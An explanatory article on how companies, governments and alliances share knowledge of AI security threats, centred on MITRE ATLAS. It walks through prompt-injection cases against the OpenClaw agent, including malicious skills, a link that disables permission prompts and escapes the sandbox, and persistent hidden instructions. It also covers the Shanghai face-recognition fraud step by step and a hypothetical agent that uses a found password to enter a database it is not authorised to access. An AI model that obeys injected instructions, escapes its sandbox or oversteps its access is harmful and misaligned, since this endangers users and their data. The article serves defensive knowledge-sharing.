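# How companies, governments and alliances share knowledge of AI security threats

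## What AI threat knowledge is and who holds it

AI threat knowledge is information about how people attack or misuse artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how those systems fail, and how to defend them. A bank that runs a chatbot and the company that trained the chatbot's model both need this knowledge, but each sees only part of what goes wrong. Companies, public bodies and military alliances have therefore set up ways to share what they know, from public catalogues of attack methods to exchanges where members would report incidents in confidence. One of the longest-running is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE runs with outside contributors. Others, including a US government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, date from 2026.

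### How people attack AI systems

Most modern AI systems learn from data. A training program adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. This gives attackers weaknesses to exploit that ordinary software does not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies these weaknesses for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards.

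The easiest attack to picture is one that alters a model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The alteration is often so slight that a person would notice nothing. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs, and doctored images that made self-driving cars swerve into the opposite lane. According to MITRE (2023), an attack of this kind on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of over $77 million.

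Poisoned training data harms a model earlier, while it is being trained. If a spam filter learns from the mail that users receive, a spammer can send messages designed to corrupt its training until it can no longer distinguish junk from ordinary mail. Researchers had found such attacks on spam filters by 2008. An attacker can also use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

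An attacker can steal a model without breaking in, by putting a large number of questions to a model that a company offers online, recording the answers and training a copy on them. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the copy is a step towards attacking the original. The attacker tests altered inputs on the copy in private until one works, then uses that input on the original.

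Large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, introduced a further weakness. They receive instructions and content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page or email that the model may later read, a method known as indirect prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs used such an email to extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the user's knowledge.

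*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives a longer list of eleven types, including attacks that exhaust a system's computing resources. Defenders have some protection against most of these, but no guarantee that it will work. Vassilev and colleagues noted in March 2025 that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack mathematical proofs of security, so people adopt a defence because it appears to work and may have to abandon it when someone finds a way around it. This kind of knowledge goes out of date, which is a large part of the reason for sharing it continuously.

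### Three kinds of threat knowledge

In every case so far, an attacker targets an AI system. Two other kinds of information are also called AI security, and people often confuse them with attacks on AI.

Some AI threat knowledge concerns breaches caused by AI agents, which are AI systems that can run programs, open files and send messages as well as answer questions. An agent can breach security without an attacker being involved. For example, an agent asked to repair a company's failing program might find an employee's password and use it to enter a database it isn't authorised to access. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately left failures without an attacker out of their taxonomy, so a defender who studied only attacks would miss this case. Some developers now disclose misbehaviour by their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed six more incidents and a framework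 for reporting "misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*.

The other is about flaws that AI has found in ordinary software. For example, a model might read a web server's code and find a mistake that would let an intruder in. The mistake is in the server's code, not the model, and it would exist even if nobody had built a language model. AI only changes how fast people find such mistakes and how many they find.

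The difference matters most for repair. A software flaw usually has a maker who can write a patch, and installing the patch fixes the flaw. A model that follows hidden instructions can rarely be fixed so simply, so its operator has to limit what it is allowed to read and do. After a breach by an agent, the likely remedies are tighter permissions and closer supervision. The categories overlap. If hidden instructions cause an agent to break into somebody's database, the event is both an attack on an AI system and a breach by an agent.

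The terms for single events are not fully settled. If an AI office assistant that reads incoming mail tends to obey text in a message, that is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used it. If an attacker uses it to make the assistant send out customer files, that is an *incident*, an event in which someone attacked an AI system or the system itself caused a security breach. If an employee happens to stop the files before they leave, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have become an incident but did no harm.

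Other sources draw these distinctions differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, has an even broader scope. Its entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm behind a "flash crash", and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), but that figure is not a count of attacks.

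### Who sees what

Knowledge of which attacks are possible is mostly public. Vassilev and colleagues put the research literature at more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024. Records of attacks that actually happened are far scarcer. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that drew 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. They also found 40 entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, an open collection of weaknesses, the newest from 2023. Records may be scarce partly because real attacks are rare, since many that work in a laboratory are probably not worth the effort for criminals. But Krawczyk and colleagues add that many attacks go unreported. Knowledge of those attacks stays with the people and organizations that were able to observe them.

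Developers can see misuse of the models they host because requests pass through their own computers. Their staff can notice an account that keeps asking for help with malicious code, or one that sends the long runs of questions typical of model theft. When developers publish a model for others to download and run, they can no longer see most misuse of it.

Customers see how AI systems fail in use. A hospital or a bank knows which records it connected to the model and what the model did with them, and the developer often knows neither. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank several banks and a hospital company for contributions to ATLAS, which suggests that users of AI know things its developers don't. But organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves, according to the Linux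 Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), though the proposal uses this claim to argue for a remedy. Customers without the right security tools may also fail to notice an attack, and so have little to report. When Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses for its 2020 account, 25 said that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the sample was small and is now old.

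A security firm that investigates the same trick at four companies can recognize a pattern where each company alone might see a one-off fault. In introducing the head of incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike to a workshop audience, NIST (2026) said his role gave him "unique visibility into emerging threat trends". Speakers' biographies tend to flatter, but the point is sound because his team responds to breaches worldwide. Such a firm still sees only the incidents its clients hire it to investigate.

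Intelligence agencies track the hacking groups that work for foreign states, partly through secret sources, and may be able to identify who is behind an intrusion when the victim cannot. They are also the least free to publish what they know. The US executive order behind the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse gives the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a consulting role in setting it up, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*.

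### Forms of cooperation

A *knowledge base* is a maintained, structured public catalogue of attack methods, defences and documented cases. Anyone can read it, so contributors have to leave out anything they need to keep confidential. Members of an *incident exchange* instead report incidents in confidence and receive processed findings in return.

An *Information Sharing and Analysis Center*, or ISAC, is a membership group through which organizations in one sector, such as banking, share security information of all kinds. A *clearinghouse* receives reports of vulnerabilities, checks them and coordinates fixes.

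Military alliances also run research groups. NATO's *exploratory teams* spend a year testing whether a subject merits a longer joint programme. The ATLAS team started an exploratory team on threats to AI systems in March 2023. *Joint guidance* is advice that the security agencies of several countries write and issue together. It covers what readers should do and seldom identifies who suffered which attack.

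Companies also share directly with their rivals. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what members share: weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking. The slides also distinguish this sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which goes one way, typically from a company to an authority, after something has happened. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

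These arrangements handle different kinds of knowledge, which their names don't make clear. The White House (2026) describes GOLD EAGLE, the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that the executive order calls for, as a system for receiving and patching cyber vulnerabilities. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, specifies software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. The word "clearinghouse" here could suggest a place to report attacks on AI, but the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is closer to that. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), proposed SAFE in August 2026. It would collect reports of AI security incidents, agent misbehaviour and operational near misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines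 as membership tops 120* (2026).

| Arrangement | Form | What it mainly handles |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Knowledge base | Attacks on AI systems, including attacks on agents |
| SAFE (proposal) | Incident exchange | Attacks on AI systems; breaches and near misses that agents cause |
| GOLD EAGLE | Clearinghouse | Flaws in ordinary software that AI has found |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sharing among member companies | Weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and their dangerous capabilities |
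| AI Incident Database | Public record of incidents | Harms of every sort that involve AI, security breaches among them |

### MITRE and the ATT&CK model

MITRE is a non-profit that runs six research and development centres for the US government. MITRE's *R&D Centers* lists their sponsors, which include the Department of War, the Federal Aviation Administration and, for the cybersecurity centre, NIST. By law, such centres may not manufacture products or compete directly with industry, which presumably makes it easier for companies to give MITRE information they would not give a competitor.

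MITRE's best-known security product, ATT&CK, began as an Excel spreadsheet, as its leader, Adam Pennington, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense*. In 2013 MITRE researchers were testing whether sensors on a network's computers could detect an intruder who had already got in. The people playing attackers and defenders needed a common language, so the researchers started writing down what real intruders do on Windows networks.

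ATT&CK sorts behaviour by tactic and technique. A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a *technique* is a way of reaching it; MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls them the "why" and the "how". For an intruder who wants passwords, the tactic is "credential access", and one technique is dumping stored passwords from a computer. With the mail-reading assistant, the tactic is getting it to carry out an outsider's commands, and the technique is hiding those commands in an email. The scheme is useful because techniques outlast particular attackers, so a defender who can detect password dumping can detect it whoever is doing it. MITRE draws most of the content from published threat intelligence and incident reports, and lets anyone use the catalogue for free.

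By 2020 security staff widely used ATT&CK. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey by the University of California at Berkeley and the security company McAfee, which found that more than 80% of companies used it in their security work. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine-learning systems laid out in the same way. Microsoft said they used this layout because security analysts already knew ATT&CK and would not have to learn a new framework. Analysts in a Microsoft survey generally thought of attacks on machine learning as a problem for the future. To persuade them otherwise, Microsoft and MITRE filled the matrix with attacks they had confirmed were effective against systems in commercial use.

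The borrowed layout also suited the subject because, as Microsoft had found, people who attack machine-learning systems combine new methods with old ones, such as phishing for a password and then moving between machines on the network. MITRE later developed the matrix into ATLAS and designed its tactics and techniques to complement those of ATT&CK, so that an analyst can follow a single intrusion across both catalogues.

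## How an attack becomes an entry in a shared knowledge base

Anyone can propose an addition to ATLAS, and MITRE's staff decide what goes in. A contributor writes up a single attack, step by step, as a *case study*. The contributor need not be the victim. For example, the AI Vulnerability Database's entry on the fraud against the Shanghai tax authority, AVID (2023), credits a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. Other contributors are companies that defend against the attacks they describe, such as iProov, a biometrics firm, and Zenity, which secures AI agents.

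### What a contributor sends in

In March 2022, MITRE published instructions for contributors and an online form called the Case Study Builder. The ATLAS team asked contributors to fill in the details of the attack, match its steps to techniques, download the result as a file and email it in (MITRE, *March 2022*, 2022). Staff would then review the file and reply with feedback.

According to MITRE's *atlas-data* (2021), the ATLAS website checks each uploaded case study against a schema, a template that specifies which fields the file must contain. This catches missing or badly formed fields, but it can't establish whether the attack happened, so the reviewers have to judge that.

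The 2022 instructions gave contributors three conditions to consider. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, by exposing data, corrupting what the system did or stopping it working. The target had to be a commercial system or one in live use. The contributor needed permission to share the information and had to follow responsible disclosure, the practice of warning a product's maker before telling the public. MITRE did not ask for logs or confirmation from the victim. By May 2026, the Secure AI project, a collaboration between MITRE and member companies, had built new submission workflows that also cover techniques and mitigations, as Cunningham and Dotter describe.

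ATLAS includes crimes, but many of its case studies come from *red teams*, people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 MITRE added the first field in the data file that shows how good the evidence for a technique is, called technique maturity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines its three levels. A technique is *feasible* if researchers have shown that it works in an academic setting, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

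People can disagree about what counts as realistic at the middle level. In December 2025 MITRE published a case study based on work by iProov's red team, who had used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to pass a remote identity check under a false name. The team did this in a test environment, according to *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025). The 2022 conditions seem to exclude such tests, so either MITRE has since relaxed them or its reviewers thought this one was close enough to a live system.

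### The Shanghai tax fraud in eight steps

Years earlier, two people in China had used a similar attack to commit fraud. From 2018 they used it to get into the Shanghai tax office's online system, where they posed as other people and sent invoices from a fake company to supposed clients. AVID puts the amount they fraudulently collected at $77 million. Its entry doesn't show how anyone arrived at that figure, and the total on false invoices can be much larger than what the fraudsters keep.

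The tax system verified users by their faces and was meant to require a live person in front of a phone's camera, but the pair fed it a video instead. The ATLAS case study *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, as republished on the website PromptRiskDB, divides the fraud into eight steps and assigns each to a tactic.

| What the pair did | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|
| Collected identity details and sharp face photos from an online black market | Reconnaissance |
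| Registered new accounts in the tax system under the victims' identities | Resource Development |
| Bought cheap, customised mobile phones | Resource Development |
| Obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app | Resource Development |
| Obtained software that turns a still photo into a video, with blinking eyes | Resource Development |
| Used the virtual camera to show the video to the face-recognition service | AI Model Access |
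| Passed the check and so impersonated the victim | Initial Access |
| Sent the false invoices through the tax system | Impact |

*Reconnaissance* covers finding out about a target, and *Resource Development* covers getting the tools for an attack, which accounts for half of the steps here. The two attackers reached the AI only at the sixth step, and they never saw the model's code or its training data. They used a virtual camera, an app that passes a stored video to other apps as if the phone's camera were filming it, so the service received what looked like a live face.

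*AI Model Access* is one of two tactics that ATLAS does not share with ATT&CK. ATLAS includes it because an attacker who can only send inputs to a public service, as here, has fewer options than one who holds a copy of the model. The other, *AI Attack Staging*, which the Shanghai pair apparently didn't need, covers preparation aimed at the model itself, such as training a copy to practise on.

Splitting an attack into steps involves some debatable choices. This case study classifies registering the accounts as preparation, but it took place inside the victim's system, so another analyst might have called it the start of the break-in. The seventh step uses a technique named "Evade AI Model", which means getting a model to give the wrong answer. It falls under *Initial Access* here because the wrong answer let the pair in. If a criminal alters a virus so that an AI-based scanner passes it as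 harmless, the technique is the same, but the goal is to escape detection. ATLAS keeps tactics and techniques separate so that a defender can look up one technique and see the different purposes it serves.

The case is useful to anyone who checks identities by video, because it shows that better face matching would not have helped. The system matched the right face, but it failed to detect that no live person was present and wrongly assumed that the phone's video feed showed what was in front of the camera. AVID's entry names the tax office as the organisation that deployed the system but leaves the developer field blank, so another office that had bought the same software could not tell from the entry that it was exposed.

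AVID labels its entry an ATLAS case study and restates what ATLAS published, so the entry doesn't independently confirm the story either. Someone who searched several databases for attacks on face recognition could easily count this fraud two or three times.

### Techniques and mitigations

A case study describes one event, while a technique has to cover every event of its kind. If a reported attack fits an existing technique, reviewers can link the two. If nothing fits, ATLAS needs a new technique or a *sub-technique*, which is a more specific variety of an existing one. In September 2025, for example, MITRE added "triggered" prompt injection as a sub-technique of prompt injection, alongside the direct and indirect kinds.

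Some proposals start from research that member companies bring to MITRE rather than from a particular incident. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes several from the project's first year. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gathered material on attacks that determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In one example, researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of its training data. The bank Standard Chartered helped identify the danger that someone who can edit a model's internal settings could switch off its safety training.

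ATLAS then lists *mitigations*, which are security concepts and types of technology that can stop a technique from working. The 2024 additions included an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models and datasets that went into a product. If a component turns out to be compromised, a buyer can use the inventory to check whether their system contains it. Intel argued for another, logging every request to a model, which lets staff notice a suspicious series of questions and investigate it later.

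Mitigations are linked to techniques rather than to whole attacks, so a defender has to find a step in the attack that they can block. PromptRiskDB links no mitigation to the phones in the Shanghai case, which is reasonable because a tax office can't stop people from buying phones. The office can make the camera check harder to fool, or review newly registered accounts that start to issue large invoices. Reviewing accounts has nothing to do with AI and might have been cheaper.

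### Releasing an entry that software can read

People can browse ATLAS on a website, but large organisations also want its contents inside their own security software. MITRE therefore keeps the whole catalogue in one structured text file, which anyone can download. Each technique has a permanent number, such as AML.T0040 for gaining access to a model through the interface that its owner offers to customers. The number lets software keep track of a technique when MITRE renames it, as it did in 2025 when "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

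MITRE also releases ATLAS in *STIX* (Structured Threat Information Expression), the standard format in which security organisations exchange threat data. STIX breaks information into objects, each with a fixed type and its own identifier. A technique becomes an "attack pattern" and a mitigation becomes a "course of action". Another object, a "relationship", records that the course of action mitigates the attack pattern. A file that holds a set of these objects is a "bundle". In ATLAS, prompt injection is an attack pattern, and guardrails, which limit what a model may output, are a course of action. A relationship links them, so a security program processing the prompt injection object can also show its user guardrails as a mitigation.

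Unlike with an ordinary document, two organisations' software will interpret the same entry in the same way. In 2024 Colter and colleagues put the ATLAS matrix into a STIX bundle that follows ATT&CK's data model and combined it with ATT&CK's data, so an analyst can now load both into one viewer.

Other organisations pass the data on. The security platform ThreatQ imports ATLAS techniques through one feed and case studies through another, according to ThreatQ's *MITRE ATLAS CDF Guide v1.0.0*. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has published ATLAS techniques in the format of MISP, a widely used threat-sharing program. These copies spread the catalogue further than MITRE could alone, but they can become outdated. One version of CIRCL's record for technique AML.T0040 still uses the term "ML model access", which MITRE has since changed to "AI Model Access".

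### How much ATLAS has grown

ATLAS went online in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, *June 2021*, 2021) and had 33 by September 2025. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques for the release of May 27, 2026. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training firm CyberDefenders, counts 57 case studies in the same release.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
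|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| March 2022 | 12 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 (CyberDefenders) | 57 (CyberDefenders) |

If that count is right, ATLAS gained more case studies in the eight months to May 2026 than in the four years before. This doesn't show that attacks on AI grew at the same rate. The totals also depend on how MITRE's editors arrange the material. The number of tactics, which represent attackers' goals, fell from 16 to 12 between 2021 and 2022, but not because attackers had fewer goals. MITRE first imported 14 tactics directly from ATT&CK, and in March 2022 it replaced the imported material with versions rewritten for machine learning.

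Much of the recent growth came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs with its member companies. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies by May 2026. The team also added a maturity filter to the website, so readers can hide techniques that have only worked in a laboratory, and began writing playbooks for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot.

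Secure AI also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. MITRE lists updates in 18 of the months from June 2021 to October 2025, or about one every three months. None came between March and October 2024, when companies were rapidly connecting language models to their own data. A monthly schedule at least limits how long a finished entry can wait for publication.

### Two weeks to catalogue OpenClaw

Even a month is slow when a new product spreads within days. Secure AI therefore helped produce what Cunningham and Dotter call the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. They don't name its subject, but it was almost certainly OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. According to MITRE's *February 2026* (2026), OpenClaw clears its user's inbox, sends emails, manages a calendar and checks in for flights. MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw on February 9, 2026, and Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation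 Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) thanks the head of the Secure AI project for contributing to it.

The investigation, MITRE (2026), covers four cases. In the first, dated January 25, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services from a configuration file, then take full control of the agent's software container by typing requests into its chat window.

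A day later, other researchers showed how to attack users through *skills*, add-ons that give OpenClaw new abilities. They hid a malicious instruction in a skill that could make the agent run any code on the user's computer, and put the skill on a public registry. They also exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

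In the February 1 case, a researcher built a web page with a malicious link. One click on it took milliseconds to change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for user permission, and break out of the restricted environment meant to contain it. On February 3, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that OpenClaw might read. The agent then ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, which let an attacker keep sending it commands remotely.

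MITRE's report came out 15 days after the first of these cases and six days after the last. It doesn't record when the staff started work, but if the dates mark when each case became public, they spent at most six days on the HiddenLayer case and at most 15 on any of them. In that time they wrote four case studies, matched them to ATLAS and identified seven techniques they considered new and unique to OpenClaw. They also drew a graph of the attack paths to find steps that several attacks shared. Prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up most often, which makes them good places for defences.

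ATLAS's case study of ShadowRay appeared in an update that Colter and colleagues announced at the end of September 2024. Unknown attackers had exploited a weakness in Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines, to steal data and computing power over seven months. One estimate put the cost to users at almost $1 billion. The weakness had come to light in late 2023, but security scans left it out because people disagreed over whether it was a flaw or a feature. ATLAS therefore took most of a year to document this real attack, compared with about two weeks for four demonstrations. One reason may be that researchers publish how their attacks work, whereas someone has to reconstruct a criminal's attack.

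The speed left gaps in the OpenClaw report. It lists mitigations as "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques that make up most of the one-click attack: following a malicious link, changing the agent's configuration and escaping to the host computer. A reader in February could learn exactly how the attack worked but found no ATLAS mitigation for its main steps. The report's advice on another weakness was more useful. OpenClaw stored text from web pages in the same memory as its user's commands, with no record of which to trust, and MITRE recommended separating an agent's components and requiring a person to approve its actions.

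### What ATLAS misses

Nobody knows how many attacks on AI systems take place, so nobody can calculate what share of them ATLAS records. A rough comparison is possible with the study that drew 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Even if the study had used all 57 case studies that ATLAS held by May 2026, with one scenario from each, at least 32 of the 89 scenarios, more than a third, would have come from outside ATLAS. The true proportion is probably higher, because ATLAS was smaller for most of its history. However, both collections are incomplete, and neither would include an attack that its victim never reported.

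Some omissions are deliberate. A case study must involve an attack, so a breach that an agent causes on its own has no obvious place in ATLAS, however much damage it does. Other omissions result from who contributes. A firm that sells identity checks will look for ways to cheat them, and a firm that secures agents will study agents. Both have given ATLAS valuable material, but there may be equally serious attacks, for example on the models that set insurance prices, that no company has a commercial reason to demonstrate. The number of entries on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how often criminals attack it.

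Critics can also object that a catalogue built on documented attacks will always be behind the attackers. MITRE's staff can start work only after someone has carried out an attack and someone else has noticed it and got permission to describe it. A defender who prepares only for the attacks in the catalogue will be unprepared for new ones. This delay matters more for AI than for older technology because AI products change so quickly. Thousands of people were downloading add-ons for OpenClaw before ATLAS had any entries on it.

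The reply is that evidence makes a catalogue worth consulting. Researchers publish thousands of papers on attacks that work in the laboratory, and a hospital's security team cannot prepare for all of them. ATT&CK takes a strict view. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, its editors reject hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams have used. They want public references that show real adversaries using a technique, and they update the content about every six months. Companies trust ATT&CK largely because its techniques have been used in real attacks.

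ATT&CK's treatment of AI suggests how much the strict rule can delay an entry. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that ATT&CK's release of October 13, 2026 added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. ATLAS already had prompt injection by September 2025, more than a year earlier. The rule doesn't account for all of the delay, since MITRE had less need to put AI attacks into ATT&CK while it had a separate catalogue for them. But a security team that relied on ATT&CK alone would have waited more than a year longer for an entry on prompt injection, while companies were giving agents access to their email.

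ATLAS's looser rule has also proved useful at least once. In September 2025 MITRE worked with Zenity, which had published its own matrix of attacks on agents, to add techniques such as changing an agent's configuration, reading passwords from that configuration and planting false information in the agent's memory. All three turned up in the OpenClaw investigation the following February. Anyone who had taken the September entries seriously would have known what to look for in OpenClaw months before most people had heard of it. So the objection is weaker against ATLAS than against ATT&CK, at least for techniques, but it still holds for mitigations, which lagged behind techniques in the OpenClaw report.

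The maturity labels are a sensible compromise between the two rules, because they let MITRE publish early without presenting laboratory results as attacks seen in the real world. But they don't measure frequency. One fraud in Shanghai is enough to make a technique "realized", and a thousand would give it the same label. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE proposed using maturity as a rough proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world, but it is not a reliable guide to that. All four OpenClaw cases came from researchers, who choose attacks that are new and interesting, while criminals tend to choose profitable ones. A bank that sets the filter to "realized" will see only techniques that someone has caught an attacker using and then agreed to make public.

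## Who joins, who pays and what membership numbers mean

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the matrix that became ATLAS, with help from 11 other organisations. MITRE put the number of organisations "engaged" in ATLAS at more than 80 in 2023 and more than 150 by December 2024. MITRE had changed what it was counting, so these figures are not reliable evidence of steady growth.

The 2023 figure comes from *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*, where Trifiletti wrote that the engaged community had "grown and shaped" the catalogue, which implies that its members contributed something. In a presentation on the Secure AI project, Liaghati and Baker (2024) used "engaged" for organisations that were "using ATLAS tools and capabilities". A bank that looks up a technique now and then would fit the second description but not the first, so the figures don't show that the number of contributors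 almost doubled. The second figure may also undercount users, since anyone can read or download ATLAS without telling MITRE.

According to the same presentation, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, CrowdStrike and more than ten other organisations developed the ATLAS mitigations with MITRE. That figure is closer to a count of contributors, and is roughly one for every ten organisations that used the catalogue. When Cunningham and Dotter described the growth of ATLAS in May 2026, they counted new techniques and case studies and gave no total for organisations.

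Organisations can take part in a shared resource at four levels. Using it is usually free. Signing up requires little more than an email address or permission to print a logo. Contributing evidence takes staff time and carries some risk. Funding the work takes money and often staff time. An organisation can skip levels. For example, iProov and Zenity supplied ATLAS with evidence, but neither is on the lists of companies that took part in Secure AI.

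### Who is behind Secure AI

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense launched Secure AI on June 11, 2024. The Center is a privately funded non-profit whose members pay for its research. Sundar (2024) announced the project in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, inviting more companies to contribute expertise and funding and separately appealing for organisations that could share incident data.

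MITRE (2024) named 16 collaborators in October 2024. Cunningham and Dotter also named 16 for the phase that ended in April 2026, but only ten organisations are on both lists.

| Sector | Both phases | 2024 only | Second phase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered | FS-ISAC | Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank |
| Security firms | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike | BlueRock, Cato Networks, HiddenLayer | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
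| Technology and industry | Fujitsu, Microsoft | Intel | Siemens |
| Consulting and IT services | Booz Allen Hamilton | – | Sopra Steria |
| Telecoms and healthcare | Verizon Business, HCA Healthcare | – | – |
| Cross-industry non-profits | – | Cloud Security Alliance | – |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* reports 17 members in the second phase, including all ten of the Center's Research Partners, its top membership tier. Nine of the ten are on Cunningham and Dotter's list. The tenth, Bank of America, is therefore probably the seventeenth member, though it may have dropped out before the end or asked not to be named.

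An organisation can keep contributing after it leaves the project. HiddenLayer is missing from the second list, but its researchers carried out one of the four OpenClaw attacks that MITRE investigated in February 2026. Five of the six newcomers have their headquarters outside the United States, which should help MITRE learn about attacks that American companies haven't seen.

The second list includes five banks and a hospital company, which are mainly users of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither list, and Microsoft is the closest to a frontier developer on both. It isn't clear why the other three stayed out. They may prefer to share with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but MITRE would then have to rely on what they choose to publish about misuse of their models.

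Paying members get influence over what the Center studies but not exclusive results, because it publishes its research for free. They propose ideas, choose which projects to join and share the cost. Research Partners also advise on the Center's strategy through its Advisory Council. Research Sponsors, the next tier down, contribute staff, expertise and other resources, but of these, only the founding sponsors have a seat on the council. Non-profits can join by invitation. The sources don't show how much each of the 16 collaborators paid towards Secure AI, so some, such as the two non-profits in 2024, may have given expertise rather than money.

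Members also benefit commercially. One member, which the Center's report doesn't name, said its projects had helped it develop a product against insider threats faster than it could have done alone. Another valued the Center's reporting as a way to show its managers a return on the money. The Center picked these comments for a report meant to attract members, but the motive they describe is believable. A security firm that helps write a catalogue of attacks will understand those attacks early and can build products around them.

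The Center counts more than 50 organisations as members and data contributors across all its work, which includes 52 projects in six years. Only about a third of those organisations took part in Secure AI, its largest project.

### An alliance that tripled in eight days

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew much faster. NVIDIA, the chip maker, launched it on July 27, 2026 to develop open tools for securing AI. SiliconANGLE reported roughly two dozen founding members, while Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported nearly 40. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published on the day of the launch, lists 37, so the higher figure is more accurate. By August 4 the alliance had more than 120 members, over three times as many as at its launch eight days earlier.

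The member list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to 122 names. NVIDIA calls them all "inaugural partners", even Amazon, which joined on August 4. Some corporate groups appear twice, for example as IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, or Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub.

Such fast growth suggests that joining required little. In eight days, many large companies could approve the use of their name, but few could negotiate terms for sharing confidential records of attacks. Akrites, another project at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, has stricter requirements. It works to repair flaws in critical open-source software and invites organisations that contribute engineers or funding, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

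NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes contributions from 19 alliance members, about one in six, including NVIDIA itself. It presents these as a selection, so the full number is higher. Uber, for example, released key parts of a system it uses to monitor more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. The system reconstructs what an agent did, from the original prompt to the outcome, so that security staff can find where it went wrong. Other contributions are older than the alliance. Amazon first released Cedar, its language for setting permissions, in 2023, and Microsoft released its PyRIT testing toolkit in 2024.

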